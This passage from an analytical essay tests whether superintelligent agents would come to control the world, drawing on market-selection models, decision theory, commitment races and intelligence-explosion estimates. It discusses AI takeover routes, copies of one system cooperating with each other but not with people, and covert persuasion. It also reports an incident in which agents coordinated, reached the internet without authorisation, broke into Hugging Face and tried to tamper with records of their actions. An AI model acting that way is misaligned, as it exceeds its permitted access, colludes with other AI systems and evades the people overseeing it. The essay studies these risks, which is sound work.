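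The theorems also concern traders that live forever. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, Bouchaud and Farmer (2020) occasionally replace agents with newcomers who know nothing of the past and start with random beliefs. The agents bet on an event whose true probability is the average of everyone's opinion, so that probability keeps changing. The agents never stop disagreeing, accurate beliefs bring no lasting advantage, and bold bets that succeed by luck create enormous fortunes.

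This exception probably applies less to machines than to people. A machine does not have to die, and it could pass everything it has learned to its successor. If so, long-lived machines would come closer to the traders in Blume and Easley's theorem than any human family does.

### Rational agents that fail together

How well a strategy does can depend on who else is using it. Blume and Easley describe an economy in which inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones, because each firm's relative profitability depends on prices, and prices change as capital moves between firms. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) models types of trader as competing populations. In this model, whether the less rational type persists depends on how the types affect each other and on differences in the frictions they face.

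Rational agents are also vulnerable as a group because they tend to reach the same conclusion. Kuhle (2015), in *Darwinian Adverse Selection*, illustrates this with two ferries, one sound and one leaking. Every rational passenger boards the sound ferry, while irrational passengers may board either. If the sound ferry sinks, all the rational passengers drown, but some irrational ones survive on the leaking one.

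In Kuhle's model, agents repeatedly choose between two technologies, and those who choose wrongly in any round are eliminated. Suppose technology A is the right choice 90% of the time. Rational agents always choose A, so they survive or die together, with a 35% chance of lasting ten rounds and a 0.5% chance of lasting 50. Agents who choose at random are each less likely to survive, but in a large enough population some of them will choose correctly every time. Similarly, a deep enough crash ruins all the investors who spread their money over the whole market, while a few people who put everything into one unusual asset survive.

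The model exaggerates the danger in one respect, because Kuhle assumes infinitely many agents of each type. If a million agents chose at random, about half would be eliminated in each round, and we would expect only one to be left after 20 rounds. A million rational agents would have a 12% chance of all surviving those 20 rounds. Irrational agents therefore survive in the long run only if there are infinitely many of them or they multiply fast enough to replace their losses.

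Kuhle's rational agents also care only about their own survival, so none of them has a reason to board the leaking ferry. A thousand copies of a machine with a shared goal might reason differently. If any surviving copy could pursue the goal, it would make sense to send a few on the leaking ferry. But this protects them only against risks they know about. If all the copies wrongly believed that the same ferry was leakproof, they might see no need to spread out. A world run by copies of one system could be more efficient than ours but more likely to fail all at once.

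### From traders to superintelligent agents

The most transferable lesson is that small advantages compound. Suppose the earlier trader, who thinks a fair coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, starts with the same wealth as an equally patient trader who knows the coin is fair. The accurate trader will typically own 99% of their combined wealth after about 225 tosses. That would take more than two centuries at one bet a year, but less than eight months at one bet a day. Machines that can find and settle many more bets than people do could therefore increase their share of wealth much faster, even with a modest advantage in accuracy.

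Advantages compound only when winners can use their gains to make larger bets. Easley and colleagues note that in auctions and online retail, a slower learner may earn less each period without being driven out of the market, unless its profits determine how much business it can do next. Similarly, an AI that gives better medical advice than a doctor doesn't automatically gain ownership of more hospitals each year.

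In the models, wealth belongs to whoever owns the account, so a person who lets a machine invest their savings gets the benefit of its judgement. Competition could put machines in charge of almost every investment while people still owned everything. This would be a step towards long-run dominance by machines only if the machines could also act against the owners' wishes, or if the owners could no longer check what the machines did.

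Where machines do own wealth, competition favours agents that reinvest nearly all their income over those that spend it on helping people or on anything else they enjoy now. Selection could therefore give more influence to agents that have distant goals and can always use more resources, even if developers rarely built them. Premise 3 is most plausible for these agents, so the selection route may supply some of the motives that the motive route requires.

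The losers in these models also agree to every trade. A trader with a steady income who never bet, borrowed or sold its future earnings would keep that income forever, no matter how clever its competitors were. People could likewise protect themselves from better traders by never trading away their land or their share of tax revenue, as long as others respected their property.

The models hold the rules of the market fixed, but a superintelligent agent might not respect those rules. The models also leave out bargaining, threats and binding commitments. An agent that owned a large part of the economy would know that its trades moved prices, and could profit by manipulating them. It might invent contracts for betting on events that no market now covers, which would bring the economy closer to the conditions of Blume and Easley's theorem and make accurate beliefs more valuable. It might also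 influence property law or seize what it wanted, in which case we could learn very little from its survival index.

People can change the rules too, and they control them at the start. Governments could tax large fortunes, forbid machines to own property or break up a firm that grew too powerful. A tax of 1% of wealth each round, paid by the accurate trader to the mistaken one, would roughly cancel the accurate trader's advantage once the two were equally rich. The market models therefore support premise 4 for agents that save alike, can bet on what they disagree about and keep what they win, but the models don't cover who would decide whether those conditions continue.

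## Whether rational agents win against other agents

The traders in the market models take prices as given, and nobody tries to predict what any one of them will do. A superintelligent agent would also have to deal with people and machines that predict its choices and respond to them. Expected utility theory is ambiguous in such cases. An agent's choice can be strong evidence of what others have already done, even though it can't change what they did, and theorists disagree about whether the agent should take this evidence into account.

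### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the game, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if she expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The contents of the boxes can no longer change when the player chooses.

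People who take one box receive on average

0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000,

while people who take both receive

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

Yet whatever the predictor did, the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. People who take one box do better on average as long as she is right more than 50.05% of the time, so the conflict arises even if her predictions are only slightly better than chance.

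Three theories give different reasons for choosing:

- Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it would cause, and holds everything else fixed. Taking both boxes can't empty the opaque one, so CDT recommends taking both.
- Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by how good the news would be that one had done it. It would be excellent news to learn that one had taken a single box, so EDT recommends taking one.
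- Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed in *Functional Decision Theory*, tells an agent to ask which output of its own decision procedure would lead to the best result. An accurate prediction depends on that output, so FDT also recommends taking one.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the player and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly, they give the same answer to 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. But an FDT agent has to imagine a fixed calculation having a different, logically impossible result. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this, and call this gap FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

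FDT and EDT agents make the same choice in Newcomb's problem but different choices in the smoking lesion problem. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. An EDT agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, while CDT and FDT agents smoke if they enjoy it. In a third problem, a driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, CDT and EDT agents would see no reason to pay, so the driver usually leaves them in the desert.

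| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Smoking lesion | Smokes | Refrains | Smokes |
| Hitchhiker, once in the city | Keeps the $1,000 | Keeps the $1,000 | Pays |

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box ask people who take both why they aren't rich if they are so smart. David Lewis, who would have taken both, replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that he never had a choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". A foolish choice is still foolish even if a good enough predictor rewards it. A character in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* similarly complains that the one-boxer had more money in front of her. If both players had faced a full box, the one who took both would have left with $1,000 more.

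Lewis called the dispute a standoff. He wanted to show that a predictor could make any theory of rationality look bad in the same way, but found that this doesn't work against EDT. Once a reliable predictor announces that she has rewarded a certain choice, EDT recommends that choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor doesn't punish rationality, because she responds only to which boxes people take, not how they decide. They would call the game unfair if she scanned players' brains and punished everyone who followed CDT. They grant that no theory can win unfair games, such as one in which a mind reader pays $1,000,000 only to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They claim that FDT seems to do at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem, but they have no exact definition of fairness. A game that punishes anyone who acts as a particular FDT agent would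 act seems to depend only on behaviour, yet that agent always loses it.

Lewis's reply defends CDT as a theory of rational choice, but only by giving up premise 4. If a rational agent can expect to leave with $1,000 while an irrational one leaves with a million, better decision-makers don't always end up with more than worse ones. A defender of premise 4 therefore has to say either that taking one box is rational or that such situations are rare.

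CDT can also do badly where nobody rewards irrationality. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, Death tells a woman in Damascus that he will come for her tomorrow. He has perfectly predicted whether she will stay or flee to Aleppo, and he will be waiting in whichever city she chooses. She can pay $1 for a random coin that Death can't predict, which would give her a 50% chance of survival. A CDT agent refuses. She treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so she calculates that picking a city herself already gives her at least an even chance, although she knows that Death will find her.

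### How often agents face good predictors

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem after 57 years because they haven't asked how the predictor works. A realistic predictor might use statistical patterns in people's age, education and other traits. She could be accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box, but Neal thinks that anyone who pictured the details would see that taking both is right. He argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the player's thoughts. Players then couldn't tell whether they were the real person or the simulation, and a simulated player who takes one box causes the predictor to fill it. CDT would therefore recommend taking one box.

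Simulating a person in this way is far beyond current technology, but anyone with a copy of a program can run it and see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect AI systems to face problems like Newcomb's frequently. Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, thinks that most supposed everyday examples of such problems aren't really like Newcomb's. A job candidate who resolves to be bold may impress an interviewer, but the resolution causes the confident manner that impresses them, so CDT also recommends making the resolution.

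An agent that can rewrite itself may not need to start with the right decision theory. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), Yudkowsky points out that an AI that would take both boxes will change itself to take only one if it foresees the game. CDT recommends the change because making it before the predictor examines the AI causes her to fill the box. But CDT gives the AI no reason to change how it responds to predictions already made, so an AI that followed CDT would still lose to a predictor who had copied its code the day before it changed itself.

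DiGiovanni, who is sympathetic to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, concludes that selection does not clearly favour agents that follow EDT or FDT. CDT agents can gain many of the same advantages by making commitments early, and some reinforcement learning algorithms favour CDT-like behaviour. Selection may therefore produce agents that choose well in situations they have met or foreseen, but that have no decision theory covering other situations.

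### Cooperation between rational agents

The prisoner's dilemma shows that agents can each choose rationally, by CDT's standard, and all end up worse off. Two agents choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, one agent's winnings are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

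Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other agent does, so two CDT agents both defect and get $1,000 each. Two agents that never noticed this argument might cooperate and get $1,000,000 each. If the agents know that they reason identically, EDT and FDT recommend cooperation. FDT agents reason that the other agent will reach the same conclusion they do.

Selection favours cooperators only if they meet each other more often than defectors meet them. If everyone meets partners at random, defectors earn $1,000 more than cooperators on average, however many cooperators there are. With these payoffs, a difference of just over 0.1 percentage points between the two meeting rates is enough to favour cooperators, but something has to cause it, such as the ability to recognise other cooperators.

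Programs can cooperate in a way that works even for CDT agents. DiGiovanni describes a program that cooperates if the other program's code matches its own and otherwise defects. Two copies of it cooperate, and no other program can exploit it. Since a single changed character would end the cooperation, researchers have also designed versions that look for a proof that the other program will cooperate.

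*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) tested how language models respond when told that their partner resembles them. Nine models played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. With no mention of similarity, all but the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. The researchers then gave the models a similarity score between 0% and 100%. Six models never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching fully to cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often because it treated the other agent as a separate decision-maker, as CDT does. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, and it never cooperated at higher scores.

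When models cooperated, they usually said it was best for themselves and seldom mentioned the total benefit to both. This looks like EDT or FDT reasoning, but it wasn't always well informed. Some models cooperated more when the score was only random noise, so a dishonest partner could probably exploit them by claiming to be similar.

### Committing first

In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and only need a way to achieve it. In the game of chicken, they want different outcomes. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose that if only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. If both go straight, they crash and each loses 10.

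In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve. The other driver will now lose 1 by swerving or 10 by crashing, so a sensible driver swerves. The reckless driver wins because the other can be relied on to respond sensibly, and would have gained nothing by throwing out the wheel against someone who never swerves.

Now suppose each driver has to decide whether to throw out the wheel before seeing what the other has done, and that both swerve if both keep their wheels. Throwing out the wheel is the better choice if the chance that the other driver has done so is below 10%. If both drivers throw out their wheels 10% of the time, neither can do better by changing, and they crash in one game out of 100. Each loses 0.1 per game on average, whereas neither would lose anything if the wheels couldn't be removed.

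*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the general version of this. It characterizes agents that care only about the consequences of their present options as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Such agents do best to commit before they learn what others have committed to, because that knowledge would make them give way. An agent that works out a rival's commitment by reasoning, even before the rival makes it, is in the same position as the driver who sees the wheel fly out, so thinking longer can make it worse off.

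In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs that have never met both modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above a certain share as bullying, and the other uses a slightly different formula for a fair share. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully, and their commitments lock them into war. Kokotajlo notes that an AI could make an irrevocable commitment just by changing its code, though he doesn't claim that this outcome is the most likely one. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) warns that credible commitments could help AIs cooperate but could also lock in incompatible demands.

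One possible defence is to refuse to reward threats. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a blackmailer demands $1,000 to prevent $1,000,000 of damage, and threatens only agents that she predicts will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay, so she blackmails them. An FDT agent refuses even after being threatened, so she usually leaves it alone. If she mistakenly threatens such agents 0.09% of the time, refusing costs them $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 that agents who pay lose. But refusal doesn't deter a blackmailer who threatens everyone without predicting their responses, and an agent that refuses then loses $1,000,000 each time.

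A milder policy is to refuse demands more often the more unfair they are. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing, and one of them considers $5 each fair. If the other demands $6, the first accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then brings in slightly less than $5 on average, which is worse than a fair split. DiGiovanni objects that this works only if the other agent has the same idea of fairness or adjusts its demands to the policy. The other agent may have committed to its demands without first checking the policy, for the same reason that the first agent committed to the policy in advance.

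*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) disputes the time pressure that supposedly forces agents to commit quickly. A superintelligent agent might well see the danger and wait. Waiting would solve the problem if its rivals waited too, but an agent that expects its rivals to wait has more to gain by committing first.

### Defining rationality as winning

A natural reply to all these cases is that a very capable agent would adopt whatever commitments benefit it. A rational driver would throw out the steering wheel if doing so wins, and a rational player would take one box if that makes people rich. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky puts this as "Rational agents should WIN." He recommends seeing which agents leave with the most money and inferring from that what is reasonable. He also thinks nobody should claim to be more rational than someone whose choice they envy,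 when anyone could have made that choice.

This is good advice for someone choosing between decision theories, but it is a poor definition for someone predicting the future. If a pundit predicts that the better player will win tomorrow's chess match, and defines "better" as whoever wins, the prediction can't fail, but it's useless to anyone placing a bet. Similarly, if "deciding better" means doing whatever gains ground, premise 4 means only that agents that gain ground gain ground. It would be true whether the world came to be controlled by careful planners or by a fanatic who never calculates anything.

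Defining rationality as winning also has odd consequences. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* presents an argument of Parfit's in which a demon scans people's brains and tortures anyone above a minimal level of rationality. People would be better off becoming less rational, and anyone who accepts the definition would have to call their resulting confused thinking rational.

Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can define rationality both as winning and as following a particular theory. He argues that the laws of winning turn out to be mathematical, and says he would abandon Bayesian reasoning if the decisions it led to systematically lost. On this view, the link between good reasoning and success was discovered, and evidence could overturn it. Premise 4 is therefore not true by definition, and it needs evidence to support it.

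In the market models of premise 4, the claim that rational agents win has content because economists could measure a trader's accuracy and patience before anyone knew who would get rich. It is harder to find an equivalent measure for dealings between agents. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue that "winning" gives little guidance about how to decide, because avoiding dominated strategies rules out too little and a method's past success supports using it only if there is reason to expect similar conditions in future. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further, denying that there is a fact about which decision theory is best, because "best" could mean several things. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, taking both boxes is the best act once their contents are fixed, but the best kind of agent to be is one known to take only one box.

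A bargaining method's success also depends on who else is bargaining. An agent that always demands $9 out of $10 does well against agents that accept any offer, but gets nothing against another agent that makes the same demand. DiGiovanni concludes that nobody can call one method more effective than another without specifying which agents it will meet. A substantive alternative version of premise 4 could be that agents better at predicting others and making credible commitments will usually gain ground on agents worse at both. Researchers could measure those abilities in advance. The claim is plausible for machines dealing with people, but much less so for two machines equally good at prediction and commitment, since they might ruin each other.

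### Whether superintelligent agents would agree

Superintelligent agents could avoid such waste if they all reached the same conclusions about how to decide. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, ten agents each receive $1,000,000 if all of them vote, but voting costs each agent $1,000. If they all know that everyone follows CDT, and none expects the rest to vote, nobody votes. FDT agents all vote, because each recognises that the others are reasoning in the same way.

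DiGiovanni doubts that agents would be so alike. Even if they endorsed the same theory, they might describe the situation differently, notice different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts in their calculations. They might also have to bargain over something important long before they finished improving their reasoning.

Near-agreement may be enough for two agents but not for many. Kundu and colleagues analyse games in which an agent that considers changing its strategy expects each of the others to make the same change with probability b. In any outcome that no agent then wants to leave, each agent's payoff falls short of the best they could get by all acting alike by at most

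R × (1 − bⁿ⁻¹),

where n is the number of agents and R is the difference between an agent's best and worst possible payoffs. If b is 0.95, the shortfall is at most 5% of R for two agents, but it could be as much as 37% for ten. In their experiments too, similarity did much less to produce cooperation when more than two agents were involved.

It is unclear whether more capable systems will agree more. Kundu and colleagues cite a finding by the AI company Anthropic that more capable language models tend to view EDT more favourably. But a model that favours a theory may not act on it when money is at stake, and the nine models they tested behaved very differently from one another. Copies of a single system are more likely to agree, because they would share much more than a theory.

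Cooperation of this kind wouldn't automatically include people. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares rejects the idea that a machine following something like FDT might have game-theoretic reasons to leave humanity a few stars. Machines that cooperate because they reason alike don't have that reason to cooperate with people, who reason differently and can't read their code. To get the machines to cooperate, people would need something else to offer or threaten. If many copies of one system can trust each other in ways that people and their governments can't, they could gain power relative to people even if each copy made decisions no better than a person's.

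## Whether superior intelligence is enough to take control

Machines that trust one another would still need the means to overrule people. Premise 5 says that they will have those means, and it combines three claims:

- Agents far more capable than people will exist.
- Greater intelligence brings greater power.
- The lead of the most capable agents will become large enough to overcome all opposition.

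Bostrom calls a lead of that size a decisive strategic advantage. The three claims need separate evidence, because machines could far surpass people at thinking and still lack the tools, allies or legal rights to do much with that ability. People often support all three with one story, in which a machine improves itself so fast that nobody can catch up.

### The intelligence explosion

Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one still. Researchers have since turned his argument into equations. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider a company whose AI systems do all of its research. If A is the quality of the company's software and E is the amount of research labour, then

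dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ.

Here β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research. Better software lets the same computers do the work of more researchers, so Chan and colleagues assume that E grows in proportion to A. Progress then accelerates if r = λ/β is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less than 1.

They take their figures from Ho and Whitfill, who studied the history of three areas of AI research and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01. Doubling the quality of the software makes further progress about twice as hard, but it also doubles the workforce, which makes research 2.64 times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, AI progress will be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

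These estimates are unreliable. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval for r includes values below 1. The data also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from hardware. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and including them would raise r.

The equation also treats a better researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, but a million mediocre physicists might never have discovered general relativity. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how cheaply it does them.

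Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that models of this kind leave out the time each cycle of improvement takes. If building each new system takes three months, there can be only four generations in a year. Each generation may bring a larger improvement than the last, and growth may be faster than exponential, but it can't approach infinity in a finite time unless the time per generation shrinks towards zero. Training a leading model can currently take three months or more, although developers can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

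### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect machines to quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that a period of rapid growth isn't enough. In 1960, researchers who fitted the same type of curve to the world's population predicted that the population, now a little over 8 billion, would become infinite by 2026.

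He gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies won approval for more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but for fewer than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also limit a whole process. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the process becomes only ten times faster. Growth also faces physical limits, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

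Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows as fast as computing power. Exponential increases in computing power have produced at best linear improvements in chess ratings and weather forecasts. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find doesn't refute Chan and colleagues, because their equation already includes it. Each improvement can be harder to find than the last and still arrive sooner if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Bottlenecks and physical limits are more serious objections because the equation leaves them out. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, so the disagreement is about how far machines will get before then. Thorstad (2022), a draft of his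 paper, called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published version calls them "undersupported". The milder claim is easier to defend because a lack of evidence for rapid growth isn't evidence that growth will be slow.

His objection is mostly about speed, and premise 5 has no deadline. He calculates that if intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. That would be too slow to call an explosion, but it could still leave machines far ahead of people for most of the long-run future. Speed matters much more to the claim that one agent could overcome all the others.

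### AI's record in 2026

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that machines can surpass the best people at difficult thinking. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is written in a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In December, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results (*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). The previous record for a whole year was four.

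A steady rise in ability could have produced this burst of solutions, so it doesn't necessarily mean that intelligence itself has exploded. Grace points out that if the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine but not ten, then humanity as a whole can't solve a ten either. The first machine that can solve one surpasses the whole profession, even though it is only slightly better than the best individual. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because a computer can check an attempted proof without waiting for an experiment. Still, it would now be hard to argue that machines will get stuck at the human level in everything that matters.

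The explosion requires AI to speed up its own development, so AI research is a more direct test of it. METR, an evaluation group, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

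Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much researchers' work must have sped up to produce this doubling. Progress depends on better software and on more computing power for training, so if only the software side has accelerated, software must be improving two to three times as fast. Discovering software improvements takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have grown four- to ninefold. Allowing for the easy ideas that researchers have already used up, Cotra estimates roughly tenfold growth, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic's staff informally report.

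Cotra presents this as a sign of how fast AI could advance, and says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But the same calculation gives Thorstad some support, since a tenfold increase in labour has only doubled the rate of progress. The acceleration will sustain itself only if better models supply more additional labour than the next doubling of the pace needs, and one year of data from one company isn't enough to show whether they will.

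People also still do some of the work. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* explains that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If those tasks prove hard to automate, they could become the slow tenth of the process in Thorstad's example.

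### From intelligence to power

Grace doubts that individual intelligence is what made humans powerful. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob owes his advantage to knowledge that earlier people built up and shared, and to banks, laws and telephones that let strangers cooperate. Among people in the same society, intelligence makes much less difference. Americans with an IQ of 130 seem to earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, which benefits them but gives them little basis for ruling others.

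We shouldn't expect a machine slightly smarter than any person to achieve what a whole society can. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant John von Neumann among them. The machine's power would also depend on whether people let it own property, sign contracts or hold office.

This is a good objection to the idea that one clever machine could conquer the world on its own, but it is much weaker against millions of machines working together. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. The same computers could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, if expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower.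 MIRI imagines a superintelligence as, at the very least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people, so that each does about two centuries of thinking every week.

Such a nation would still have to wait for experiments. Suppose developing a drug takes three years of thinking and seven years of trials. Thinking 10,000 times as fast would reduce the total from ten years to about seven. MIRI accepts that test cycles are a bottleneck, but argues that very fast thinkers would find ways around it. Engineers who design space probes can't tolerate many failures, so they plan carefully and run cheap simulations first. A superintelligence could approach every project this way. It might also prefer very small machines or engineered microorganisms, which it could test and multiply quickly.

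Simulation also has limits, because small errors in a chaotic system grow until they ruin the forecast. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown about a thousandfold. The forecast is then useful for about 20 days, and measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately adds only another 20. Grace suspects that human affairs may be similar, with the world so uncertain that slightly more complicated schemes soon fail. In other tasks, people are already near the best possible performance. No machine can beat a careful person at noughts and crosses, and few people would pay much for a superhumanly designed fork.

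These limits hold back science more than they protect people in a conflict. A general doesn't need to predict next month's weather if they can predict tomorrow's better than the enemy can. Attack can also be quicker than defence. Chan and colleagues give the example of a virus, which spreads by itself once someone has made it, while a vaccine must be manufactured, transported and given to each person.

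### Persuasion and hacking

A machine without a body or a bank account could still act through people if it could persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter most here because they show that AI can persuade people to give money.

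Influencing people secretly seems much harder than persuading them openly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

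The contrast suggests that an AI couldn't easily manipulate a population without anyone noticing, at least by present methods. But it might not need to, because it could argue openly, and perhaps correctly, that it should run the power grid because it would prevent blackouts. Persuasion may not work as well when people have a lot to lose. Someone who gives a canvasser $20 may still refuse to give a machine command of an army, particularly if other people or other machines are arguing against it.

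Machines can also gain access to computer systems without permission. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with records of their actions. The incident shows that capable agents can gain access their developers didn't intend them to have, but not that they could have kept what they took once people started looking for them.

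### One leader or many rivals

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead that would let its holder dominate the world. He thinks that if an intelligence explosion takes days or months, a single project will probably gain such a lead and could then form a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top. Slower growth would give competitors time to catch up and people time to react. Thorstad therefore thinks that anyone who drops the assumption of an intelligence explosion must explain in much more detail how machines would take control using more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, making money and influencing people.

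The leading AI companies aren't far ahead at present. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated in December that the best model with freely downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May that put the gap at four months. The leading companies' real lead is probably longer, since they use new systems internally before releasing them, but a few months would normally be far too little time to take control of the world.

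A lead of fixed length becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. Suppose that software quality doubles every 4.5 months, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, and that the follower repeats everything the leader does exactly three months later. The leader's software is then better by a factor of 2^(3/4.5), or about 1.6. If progress speeds up, the gap stays at three months but contains more doublings:

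| Speed of progress, relative to today | Time per doubling | Leader's advantage from a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 months | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 2.3 months | 2.5 times |
| 5 | 0.9 months | 10 times |
| 10 | 0.45 months | 102 times |

Ord warns more generally that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything.

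Even a hundredfold advantage may not be decisive. If the leader had 1% of the world's computers and used them 100 times as productively as everyone else, it would only match the rest of the world combined. It would also start without most of the world's factories, soldiers and nuclear weapons. But to stop the leader, the rest of the world would have to notice the danger before the next few doublings and act together. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could tempt rivals to threaten or attack the leader first.

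The follower might also close the gap. It could steal the leader's software, hire its researchers or learn from its published work, all of which become more valuable as the leader's advantage grows. If the leader ran into a bottleneck, the follower would reach it three months later. A single winner therefore seems likely only if growth is very fast, continues for long enough and depends on advances that the follower can't obtain from the leader.

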